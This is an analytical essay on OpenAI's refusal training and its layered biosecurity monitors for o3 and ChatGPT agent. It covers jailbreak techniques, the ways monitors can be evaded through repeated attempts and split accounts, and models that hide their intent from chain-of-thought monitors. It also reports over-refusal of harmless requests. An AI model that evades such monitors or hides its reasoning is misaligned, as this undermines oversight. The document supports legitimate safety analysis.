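| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is too large to be chance, but part of it comes from grading an older model against newer rules. The 2-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could be chance, because a sample of 596 prompts has a margin of error of almost 3 points. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but it also graded its own answers. The check against human labels makes a large grading bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

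These figures don't measure how well training prevents misuse. The prompts are simple, everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe left adversarial ones for later. The total gives every prompt equal weight, so writing two extra haikus counts as much as giving instructions for a weapon. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. With two or three prompts per clause, the test would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts, which a patient attacker could still exploit.

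OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training may lag behind a new version of the Spec or accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it, and no training can cover every situation that comes up in real use. A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. This last problem is the most serious for refusals, because attackers look for unfamiliar situations. OpenAI writes that deliberative alignment helps but is not "a complete solution".

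### Rules or values

Some critics think OpenAI is trying to teach the wrong thing, because a model that follows rules and sits behind filters may behave well without having any values of its own to fall back on. They usually compare OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents that document as an account of Claude's values and of "the kind of entity we would like Claude to be", with the reasons explained at length.

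Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's five values are still principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character and virtue. If anything, Mowshowitz thinks, the gap has widened. In the 2026 revision, OpenAI dropped the headings about loving humanity and being curious, calling this the retirement of style guidance. Mowshowitz would have given both headings more authority and objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Mowshowitz also thinks that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

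The objection is serious when applied to misuse, because people write rules for the dangers they foresee. If an attacker finds a harmful request that no rule covers, a model that only follows rules has no reason to refuse, and under the Spec it should not refuse. A monitor that checks answers against a written policy may have the same gap and let the answer through. A model that cared about the people who might get hurt could still notice the danger, and it might be the only layer able to.

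OpenAI replies that intelligence can't settle questions of value. A more capable model will be better at mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but there is no agreed answer to how much risk justifies withholding information from a student. If the only rule is to be helpful and safe, the model chooses, and the public has no text to criticize or change. With a written rule, people can argue about what it should allow, test whether the model follows it and hold OpenAI to account when OpenAI changes it.

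OpenAI also doesn't want a model to act on its own idea of the good. It regards benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI writes that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, it would be judging morality on everyone's behalf. A model that weighs each case on its merits is also less secure, because an attacker can try to sway it with a moving story about a sick child or an urgent appeal to save lives. Under the Spec, the model should follow the rule despite such appeals and not debate it.

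The two positions have moved closer in some respects. OpenAI concedes that written rules can't capture everything that matters about a model's behavior. In October 2026, it wrote that models need to understand human values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the revision as an echo of Anthropic's approach. OpenAI is also exploring new training methods to teach the five values, but has not yet published results.

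The case for an absolute rule seems stronger for biological weapons, because OpenAI can name the danger in advance and a single persuasive exception could be disastrous. The critics are more convincing about harms that nobody has thought to write down. Neither approach makes the model reliable enough to do without monitors. Anthropic grants that Claude might not always live up to its constitution, and in OpenAI's own test, its most compliant model failed 11% of the ordinary prompts. OpenAI's argument that the public can inspect its rules is weakest on biology, where the company has good reason to keep the most important details secret.

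## December 2024 to April 2025: deliberative alignment and the first biology monitor on o3

Until late 2024, OpenAI's models had to infer the company's safety rules from the scores given to sample answers. They also had to respond to each request immediately, with no time to think through borderline cases. Melody Guan and 14 colleagues at OpenAI blamed these two limits for many jailbreaks and needless refusals, and developed deliberative alignment to remove them.

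OpenAI used deliberative alignment on its o-series of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (December 5, 2024), the company credited the models' reasoning about its policies with state-of-the-art results on certain benchmarks for illicit advice and known jailbreaks. It described the method in *Deliberative alignment* on December 20, 2024.

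### Teaching the rules, then removing them

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data, and a set of prompts sorted by category of harm. Suppose one prompt is the earlier question about growing a dangerous bacterium. OpenAI inserts the policy for that category into the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message, and the model reasons and answers with the policy in view. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method OpenAI later built on this one, says the model is also instructed to decide whether to comply or refuse. Its reasoning therefore refers to the policy, and might note that growing conditions are a step toward multiplying a pathogen and conclude that the model should refuse.

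A judge, which is another reasoning model with access to the policy, then scores the results, and OpenAI discards examples with unsafe answers.

Next, OpenAI deletes the policy from the examples that are left and fine-tunes the model on the question, the reasoning and the answer. In symbols, the examples come from

(reasoning, answer) ~ model(policy, question),

but fine-tuning raises

P(reasoning, answer | question).

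The model has to produce reasoning that refers to a rule no longer in its prompt, so it learns the rule's content and learns to consult it. Older methods, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, used written rules to label or grade the training data but did not teach the model the text of those rules.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) points out that keeping the policies in the system prompt would make the prompt very long, which slows the model down, and that the model might still overlook the relevant rule. Rules trained into a model are still harder to change than a monitor's, but retraining costs less than it used to because models write and grade the examples, so people don't have to write sample answers.

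### What the judge sees

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers safety prompts without the policy, and the judge, which still has the policy, supplies part of the reward. This trains the model to use its reasoning more effectively.

A judge could grade the chain of thought as well as the answer, but if training penalizes bad intentions in the reasoning too heavily, a model can learn to misbehave without writing them down. Anyone reading its reasoning would then see nothing wrong. In the later method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues had their reward models score only the prompt and the final answer. Fine-tuning still shapes the reasoning directly because the model imitates whole chains of thought, but imitation doesn't reward it for finding new ways to hide something.

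Readable reasoning also helps separate monitors. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section on monitoring the chain of thought to the web version of the system card for o3, a later model in the series. Monitors that could read the chain of thought were substantially more informative than those that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI also tested whether o3 would follow a user's instructions about how to write its reasoning. Its success rate fell to about 1% for longer chains of thought, so an attacker would have trouble getting the model to keep incriminating material out of its reasoning just by asking.

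### Results on jailbreaks and needless refusals

In OpenAI's main example, a user asks how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The user writes the request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, identifies the trick, goes through the policy on facilitating wrongdoing and decides to refuse, which it then does in one sentence.

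OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests included StrongREJECT, which combines harmful requests with common jailbreaks, and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. On StrongREJECT, OpenAI scored each model against the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request, which reflects a determined attacker better than averaging over all of them. OpenAI reported that o1 was better at avoiding harmful answers and also more permissive with harmless requests. Earlier training had tended to improve one while worsening the other, as in Mu and colleagues' experiment.

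OpenAI also reported that the training generalized well to unfamiliar situations, but outside evidence on o1 is less favorable. *Don't Command, Cultivate*, first released in November 2024, found o1 relatively safe but still vulnerable, especially when attackers encoded a harmful request as mathematics, so recognizing a simple cipher evidently didn't protect the model against every kind of disguise.

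In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz thought most jailbreaks seen in practice should fail against a model that first reasons about what the user really wants. But OpenAI tested with jailbreaks designed for models that don't reason this way, and Mowshowitz expected attackers to develop new ones aimed at the chain of thought. A high score on known jailbreaks may therefore overstate how well the model will resist attacks a few months after release.

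### How much the written rules add

Some of o1's improvement over GPT-4o may come simply from reasoning before answering, which GPT-4o doesn't do, so the comparison can't show how much came from teaching o1 the policies.

Several later studies suggest that reasoning accounts for a good part of it. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, by Wang, Qin and colleagues, found that models with ordinary refusal training often fail on unfamiliar jailbreaks, but that safety improved significantly as the researchers sampled more answers and kept the best one. The models already knew enough to answer safely but didn't use that knowledge consistently, and a chain of thought may help them do so. *Don't Command, Cultivate*, which also studied open-source models, found that prompting or training them to analyze requests carefully made them safer.

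Long lists of rules may even do some harm, because a model can apply them too rigidly. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compares training on extensive written codes with training on simpler codes plus example cases. The extensive codes only sometimes made models less harmful and consistently made them less helpful. The simpler codes with cases led to safer behavior that carried over better to new situations.

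Reasoning can also lead a model to comply with a harmful request. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a store, some reasoning models assume without evidence that the user is a security professional testing the store's defenses, and then explain how to do it.

OpenAI hasn't published its detailed policies or data, so outsiders can't repeat its training exactly. *STAR-1* (2025) describes a substitute. The researchers wrote policies for eight categories of harm, based on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They then paired these policies with 41,000 requests and had the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reason about each request using the relevant policy.

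Pathmanathan and Huang used the resulting collection of prompts to train six small "student" models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning written by larger "teacher" models. The students learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe behavior from before the training. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try drew mostly safe ones. The unsafe answers could be traced to the student as it was before this training, because its internal activity was closer to the trained student's on unsafe answers than on safe ones.

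The researchers picked whichever of the eight answers had internal activity least like the original model's. On three jailbreak benchmarks, this reduced the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28%, 31% and 35%. It still reduced the rate by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning, so that stage had not removed the old behavior either.

These results may not carry over to o3, because OpenAI's models are far larger and train on examples generated by a model of the same kind, not by a different teacher. But the pattern matters for misuse because an attacker can send the same request many times. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, eight attempts have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of producing at least one harmful answer. A separate monitor can catch that answer, and repeated attempts can also draw attention to the account.

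Mowshowitz called the results so far excellent for the narrow purpose of getting a model to follow OpenAI's content policy, but wrote that using deliberative alignment as the primary alignment strategy would "scare the hell out of me". Mowshowitz worries partly that a model generates and judges its own training data, which could entrench an early mistake, and also thinks that learning to follow written rules more accurately doesn't help if the model's underlying goals are wrong. These objections apply mostly to relying on the method to control much more capable models that might deceive their developers. They apply less to using it to teach models to refuse harmful requests, because people can check the answers.

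### o3's refusal scores

OpenAI kept using deliberative alignment as it released more reasoning models. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, January 31, 2025) credits the method with matching the state of the art on certain safety benchmarks. OpenAI released the larger o3 and the smaller o4-mini that spring.

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), dated April 16, compares both models with o1. Most of the scores below are for not_unsafe, the share of answers that an automated grader finds not to violate OpenAI's policy. The second row shows the share of harmless requests on safety-related subjects that the model answered.

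| Test | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests, range across categories | 0.98–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Harmless requests answered | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Challenging harmful requests | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Jailbreaks collected from human testers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The standard test is too easy to show differences between the models. On the challenging test, o3 broke the policy in about 8% of its answers. It scored lowest on threatening hate speech, at 0.82, down from o1's 0.91. It scored 0.91 on nonviolent illicit requests and 0.96 on violent ones. On requests for self-harm instructions, it scored 1.00, up from o1's 0.85. OpenAI described the results as roughly on par with o1, so four months of work on more capable models had not made their refusals clearly more reliable.

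o3 also refused 16% of the harmless requests. OpenAI picked these to resemble harmful ones (one asks for a Spanish translation of the sentence "How do I build a bomb?"), so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals. It is still a high rate for a method that OpenAI had promoted partly as a cure for needless refusals.

ChatGPT shows users a summary of o3's chain of thought as well as its answer, so a refusal in the answer doesn't cover everything they see. The summarizer scored 0.95 on the standard test, lower than o3's answers scored in any category. Training also didn't fully teach o3 to put system messages above user messages. When the two conflicted, o3 followed the system message 79% of the time, compared with 85% for o1. This matters because jailbreaks often involve a user trying to override higher-priority instructions.

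These refusal tests have no biology category. The card's evidence on biological refusals comes from a capability test with long questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. Versions of o3 and o4-mini trained only to be helpful scored above 20% on every stage, while the versions OpenAI was preparing to launch refused all the questions about operational planning.

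### A monitor on models rated below High

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached High capability in any of the framework's three categories, though both were close in biology. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in writing, both scored above 63%, the score of a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile, but neither exceeded the experts' consensus score of 80%. On 108 open-ended questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, only a helpful-only version of o3 with web access beat the median PhD scientist, who scored 42%. OpenAI had already warned in February that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and it expected them to gain that ability soon.

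The models were rated below High, so the Preparedness Framework did not require a Safeguards Report. OpenAI still added a reasoning monitor for biological and chemical risks before the release. The monitor could block answers and resembled one OpenAI already used for GPT-4o's image generation. OpenAI had also filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data and trained the models to refuse high-risk biological requests. It was still developing classifiers to identify risky biological prompts so that it could act against the accounts that sent them.

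To test the monitor, OpenAI used conversations from a red-teaming campaign on biological risks. The testers spent about 1,000 hours on it and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated its blocking logic on those conversations. The monitor would have missed four of them, so its recall was

305 / 309 = 98.7%.

This comes close to the test that stacked layers require, because it used conversations that had already gone wrong rather than a list of harmful questions. The card doesn't identify which version of the model the testers attacked. If it was close to the released version, skilled testers still produced an unsafe conversation about once every three hours with a model that declined every plainly worded question about operational planning. If it was a helpful-only version, the 309 conversations show nothing about refusals, and the requests may have been easier for the monitor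 to catch because the testers had less reason to disguise them.

### How much the 98.7% figure can support

The monitor missed only four of the 309 unsafe conversations, too few to estimate its recall precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 96.7% to 99.6%, so the monitor could be missing anywhere from one in 30 unsafe conversations to one in 280.

That calculation assumes that the 309 conversations are independent of each other. They probably aren't, because a tester who finds a trick that works is likely to use it again. If the conversations contain only 50 or so distinct tricks, they tested the monitor on much less variety than 309 independent attacks would have, and the real uncertainty is larger. The interval also applies only to attacks like the ones in the sample, not to methods that nobody tried.

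The test also left out attackers who change their approach after the monitor blocks them. OpenAI acknowledged this and wrote that it relied on additional human monitoring to deal with them. Even an attacker who learns nothing from being blocked can succeed through repetition. If every attempt gets past the model and has an independent 1.3% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 48%. A real attacker could do better by noticing which wordings trigger a block and avoiding them.

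OpenAI relies on human review to stop the most persistent attackers. This is reasonable, because dozens of blocked biology conversations from one account are a strong warning sign, and the monitor doesn't need to catch every attempt if reviewers ban the user early enough. But an attacker can spread attempts across several accounts. OpenAI measured the automated part of the defense, but the card gives no figures on how quickly reviewers act or how many such users they find.

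OpenAI also didn't report the false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that the monitor would block. All 309 conversations in the test were unsafe, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Without a test on ordinary questions from students and biologists, readers can't calculate precision or tell whether the monitor achieved its high recall by distinguishing dangerous details from harmless ones or by blocking a large share of biology questions.

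### Which layer was primary for o3

The trained model was the first layer to act, because it could refuse a biological request before there was any answer for the monitor to block. Its training also covered hate speech, self-harm, crime and everything else in the refusal tests, while the new monitor dealt only with biological and chemical risks.

The published results don't show whether the monitor or o3's own refusals were more effective, because the system card has no results for both on the same biological attacks. The monitor's 98.7% comes only from conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe, while o3's 0.92 on challenging requests comes from other subjects and includes requests that the model handled easily.

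The card includes one test of several layers together, for image generation. o3 can't make images itself, but it can call, or refuse to call, a separate tool that has its own safeguards. On adversarial prompts, those safeguards combined with GPT-4o's refusals scored 0.96 for safety and allowed 86% of harmless requests. With o3's refusals instead, the safety score was 0.98, but only 55% of harmless requests were allowed. OpenAI described the two as performing at parity, which is fair only for safety. Since the other safeguards were the same, the drop probably came from o3's stricter refusals, which added very little protection to a system that already blocked most harmful images.

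For biology, OpenAI based its argument for releasing o3 on the capability rating, not on refusals or the monitor. OpenAI assigned that rating by testing what the models could do without refusals, so it would have been the same even if both safeguards had failed completely. Under its own framework, OpenAI could have released o3 with no biological safeguards. It added the monitor as a precaution in case the rating was wrong, and to prepare for models that would cross the threshold.

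OpenAI treated the monitor as the more important of the two new precautions. It described the monitor first and published a recall figure for it, but listed the training to refuse high-risk biological requests among "other mitigations" without a score. In the GPT-4 report two years earlier, monitoring had been the backup. OpenAI first had to rely heavily on its biology safeguards in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in that category and added a two-tier monitor.

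## July 2025: ChatGPT agent and the two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. The model is in the same family as o3 and can research the web, operate a browser, run code and read a user's files and email. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company therefore had to justify the release by showing that its safeguards were good enough, rather than by saying that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

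### Rating the model High without definitive evidence

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025), OpenAI predicted that its upcoming models would reach the High capability level. It said that waiting for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be was unacceptable. It also conceded that its capability tests rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how people would make biological weapons. OpenAI had used its experience with o3's safeguards to improve its monitors and fix problems in human review.

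A month later, OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards anyway as a precaution. The framework allows this because OpenAI bases its ratings on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence and starts work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

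The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, a version of ChatGPT agent trained only to be helpful did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40%. On the 108 open-ended questions about laboratory procedures that OpenAI had also given to o3, the new model scored highest but stayed below the median PhD scientist's 42%. (In April, OpenAI had reported 43% for o3 with web access. It lowered that score after further work to remove contamination, which happens when a model can look up the answers.)

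The clearest gains were in research. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten questions that require a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version and rated its success at about 7.7 on average, on a scale of 1 to 10. They thought it would help graduate students and researchers from other fields more than beginners, who would still need laboratory skills and judgment. The model also made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

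OpenAI argued that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor alone, could together carry a model over the threshold. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, was blunter in remarks quoted in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025). Barak couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills.

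If small steps can add up to High, o3 may already have reached it. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* fairly criticizes the April rating on this point, noting that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties and that OpenAI never explained why this wouldn't help a novice.

A later laboratory trial suggests that the July rating was cautious. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that use harmless stand-ins to model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models, including o3, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without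 it.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Their pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. A dramatic benefit for novices is therefore unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025, but a modest one remains possible. Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

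### The threat model and the taxonomy

OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity experts to establish how someone might use its models to make a weapon. The resulting threat model has two main routes. In the first, which the High threshold is based on, a novice uses the model to acquire or create a known biological threat and deploy it. In the second, the model directly helps an expert create, modify and deploy a known threat. The biosecurity experts raised the second route as an additional concern, and OpenAI prepared for it before the launch.

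The team then divided the work of turning a respiratory virus into a weapon into phases and listed dozens of techniques that an attacker might use. It called a step critical if failing at it would stop or significantly slow an attacker, several kinds of attacker would need it, and AI could play a central part in completing it. OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. Much of its later argument depends on this conclusion, because reviewers would have many chances to notice someone who needs help for that long.

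From the threat model, OpenAI developed a taxonomy of biological content. Its most important categories are these:

| Category | What it covers | What the model should do | What the monitor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help with hardly any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Refuse | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, propagation, stabilization or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent, even for vaccine or drug research | Stay at a high level, with no detailed, actionable help | Block detailed help |
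| Low-risk dual-use | General explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work or obtain materials | Answer in general terms | Let it through |

The growing conditions for a dangerous bacterium are high-risk because they help someone propagate it, while an explanation of how it causes disease is low-risk.

OpenAI used the same taxonomy to train the model, build the monitors and select accounts for human review. The shared definitions keep the layers from conflicting. If the monitor's policy were stricter than the model's, for example, the monitor would block answers that OpenAI had trained the model to give.

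However, a mistake in the taxonomy affects all three layers. If the taxonomy classifies a dangerous kind of help as low-risk, the model gives that help, the monitor lets it through and nobody reviews the account. OpenAI lists incomplete policy coverage among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit, and acknowledges that experts don't fully agree on where to draw the line for dual-use technology. It therefore draws the line conservatively, and expects to refuse harmless questions more often than it lets harmful answers through.

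### From the user's message to a ban

When someone asks ChatGPT agent about the bacterium, the trained model may decline or give a safe, general answer. But OpenAI writes that "we do not rely solely on this training for safety", and it uses two more models to check the conversation in real time.

The first tier is a topical classifier, a fast model that checks only whether content concerns biology. If it does, the classifier passes it to the reasoning monitor, which determines where it belongs in the taxonomy and whether the user may see it. Content unrelated to biology, such as a dinner recipe, never reaches the monitor. A question about yeast in bread dough might, and the monitor should then allow the answer.

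The two tiers run on all ChatGPT agent traffic, and in each turn they check the user's message, the model's calls to external tools and the final output. Checking tool calls is important because an agent can do harm before it writes an answer, such as by placing an order or running a design program. OpenAI acknowledges that prohibited information may still appear briefly in the visible record of the agent's work, or in a summary of its reasoning, even when the monitor blocks the final answer. It considers this material unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm, but publishes no test of that.

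Account enforcement works more slowly. Automated systems scan conversations for possible violations, and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, decide whether to ban the user. OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from returning under other accounts and may notify the police in extreme cases.

When a jailbreak gets past all of this, OpenAI relies on what it calls rapid remediation. A team looks for new jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent's traffic, on social media and in reports from a bounty program. It reproduces the attack, confirms that the safeguards missed it, and patches the automated systems. It may also revise the policy and the safety tests, and decide whether the model needs retraining. Separate monitors suit this process better than model training does, because OpenAI can patch a monitor without retraining the model.

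In *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a fresh conversation. OpenAI vetted the participants and had them sign nondisclosure agreements, which keeps working attacks out of circulation but also makes it hard for the public to learn how many people succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI made a successor to this bounty program permanent and raised the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

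The system card groups these safeguards differently from the framework. In the framework, robustness is a claim about the model, and monitors belong to a second claim, usage monitoring. In the card, OpenAI counts the two-tier system toward robustness, alongside training, and uses the second claim only for help that gets past both. OpenAI therefore now claims that the model and the monitors together can withstand attack, rather than the model alone.

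### Test results for each layer

OpenAI tested the training, the classifier and the monitor separately, using different material for each.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Challenging prompts written by red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 0.879 not_unsafe |
| Trained model | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 not_unsafe |
| Topical classifier | Prompts and answers representing real traffic | 0.960 recall, 0.737 precision |
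| Reasoning monitor | Difficult biology cases labeled by experts | 0.838 recall, 0.647 precision |

With training alone, ChatGPT agent answered the red-teamers' prompts safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which OpenAI had not treated as High. OpenAI says other safeguards have to handle the remaining 12.1%. Because the prompts are fixed, this test, like the test of o3's monitor, does not cover attackers who adapt.

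OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. About a quarter of what it flags isn't biology, but these false alarms do little harm because they only send extra content to the monitor. A miss is more serious because the monitor never sees that content, at least at that check.

This monitor had the hardest test because OpenAI deliberately included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk content. Its recall was 83.8%, so it missed about one in six of the cases that OpenAI already knew to be difficult. The monitor on o3 had a recall of 98.7%, but on an easier selection, so the lower figure doesn't mean that this monitor was worse.

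The precision of 0.647 means about 35% of the content it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI writes that it favored recall and that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses. The effect on ordinary biologists is hard to estimate from this test, because harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic, which lowers precision, but most real questions are easier to judge than the ones in the test.

### A rough estimate for the layers together

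These figures allow a rough calculation of how much harmful content would get through the whole system. To stop an unsafe answer, the classifier has to recognize it as biology and the monitor has to recognize it as dangerous. If the two are independent, together they catch

0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804, or about 80%.

Training leaves 12.1% of the red-teamers' prompts with an unsafe answer, so the share that gets past everything is

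0.121 × (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.024, or about 2.4%.

Out of 1,000 such prompts, the model would handle 879 safely, the two-tier system would block about 97 of the other 121 answers, and about 24 would reach the user. For prompts that resemble real traffic, the trained model fails to handle 3.1% safely, and unsafe answers would reach the user for about 0.6%.

Neither result is a real-world failure rate. The estimate multiplies scores from three different tests, and nobody knows how the monitor would have done on the answers that the model got wrong. The layers may also fail on the same requests. If the monitors caught only half of the unsafe answers, 6% would get through. Other errors overstate the failure rate. OpenAI chose the monitor's test cases for their difficulty, and the system checks each turn at several points, so it may catch at one point what it missed at another.

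The card reports no test of the monitors on the answers that had already gotten past the model's training.

Even as a rough figure, 2.4% is far from the standard OpenAI had described in public. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000 performance" would be enough and that the company needed "near perfection". The 2.4% figure is about one in 42, though Heidecke didn't specify what the rate should count. Heidecke also said that people would have to catch harmful uses that automated detection missed and act before any harm occurred.

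The estimate also shows why bans could help. For every unsafe answer that got through, the attacker would have made about 42 attempts, and the monitors would have blocked about four other unsafe answers. Someone experimenting with prompts would therefore trigger repeated warnings. But an attacker who has already found a reliable jailbreak no longer needs to experiment and may not trigger any more.

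### Expert attacks on the safeguards

OpenAI brought in several groups of testers. In the main campaign, 16 experienced red-teamers with relevant PhDs attacked a pre-release version of the product that had early versions of the monitors. They sent in 179 submissions, including 110 in which they believed they had obtained unsafe help. They thought the other 69 contained safe content worth reviewing, including 25 needless refusals. OpenAI scored the submissions against its threat model and found that 16 exceeded its internal thresholds for biological risk. In each case, it either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

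The gap between 110 and 16 could mean that the testers overestimated what they had found, or that OpenAI's thresholds were lenient. OpenAI keeps the thresholds private, so outsiders can't tell which. According to the June post, such tests are generally difficult because most people who are good at jailbreaking know too little biology to judge the answers, and most biologists have little experience with jailbreaks. OpenAI paired the two groups for its most sophisticated tests.

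FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which bypassed some layers of the safeguards but not all. It judged the model more resistant to biological jailbreaks than others it had tested comparably. FAR.AI also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a "single point of failure" if compromised. It still preferred this to checking only the final output, because a monitor with access to the reasoning can consider how the model interpreted the request.

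The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had much more access than an attacker would. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute's testers could read OpenAI's internal biology policies and the monitors' chains of thought, and could turn off some safeguards to test others in isolation. OpenAI also switched off account bans for them. Over four rounds of testing, which started on o3 with an older set of safeguards, they found seven universal attacks. The attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. When OpenAI published the system card, it had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing.

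The work continued until the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In some cases, the product's configuration let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, regardless of how well a model recognized dangerous biology. A monitor's recall score can't reveal this kind of failure, because the monitor never examines the content.

OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that, by the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably be banned before finding one. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and the in-depth access but gives no results of its own. The prediction about bans is plausible but still an inference, since OpenAI had turned the bans off.

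OpenAI tested enforcement separately by sending two days of red-team traffic through its review process. Every red-teamer active on those days entered the high-risk review queue, and staff banned them all. That is a good result against people who attacked the model openly and intensively. The card doesn't report how long the bans took or how many innocent users the same process would have flagged.

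### The test with novices

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, would help people who knew little biology. The main group were contractors trained in other scientific and technical fields. Each took two one-hour quizzes on producing a biological agent, one on anthrax and one on the toxin abrin. They could use ChatGPT agent for one quiz and only search engines and similar resources for the other.

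| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as an improvement of 0.6 standard deviations, and found none. The data are reasonably good evidence against an effect of that size, but not against a smaller one. On the abrin quiz, the average difference was about 6 points in favor of ChatGPT agent, with a rough 95% interval from 3 points worse to 15 points better.

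The study also can't show that the safeguards caused the low scores. No group used a version without safeguards, and given the one-hour limit, the scores might have been just as low with a fully helpful model. An hour is also very short compared with the weeks or months in the threat model. OpenAI cites this one-hour quiz as evidence that users are unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge from many small, harmless-looking requests, but it is weak evidence for that claim.

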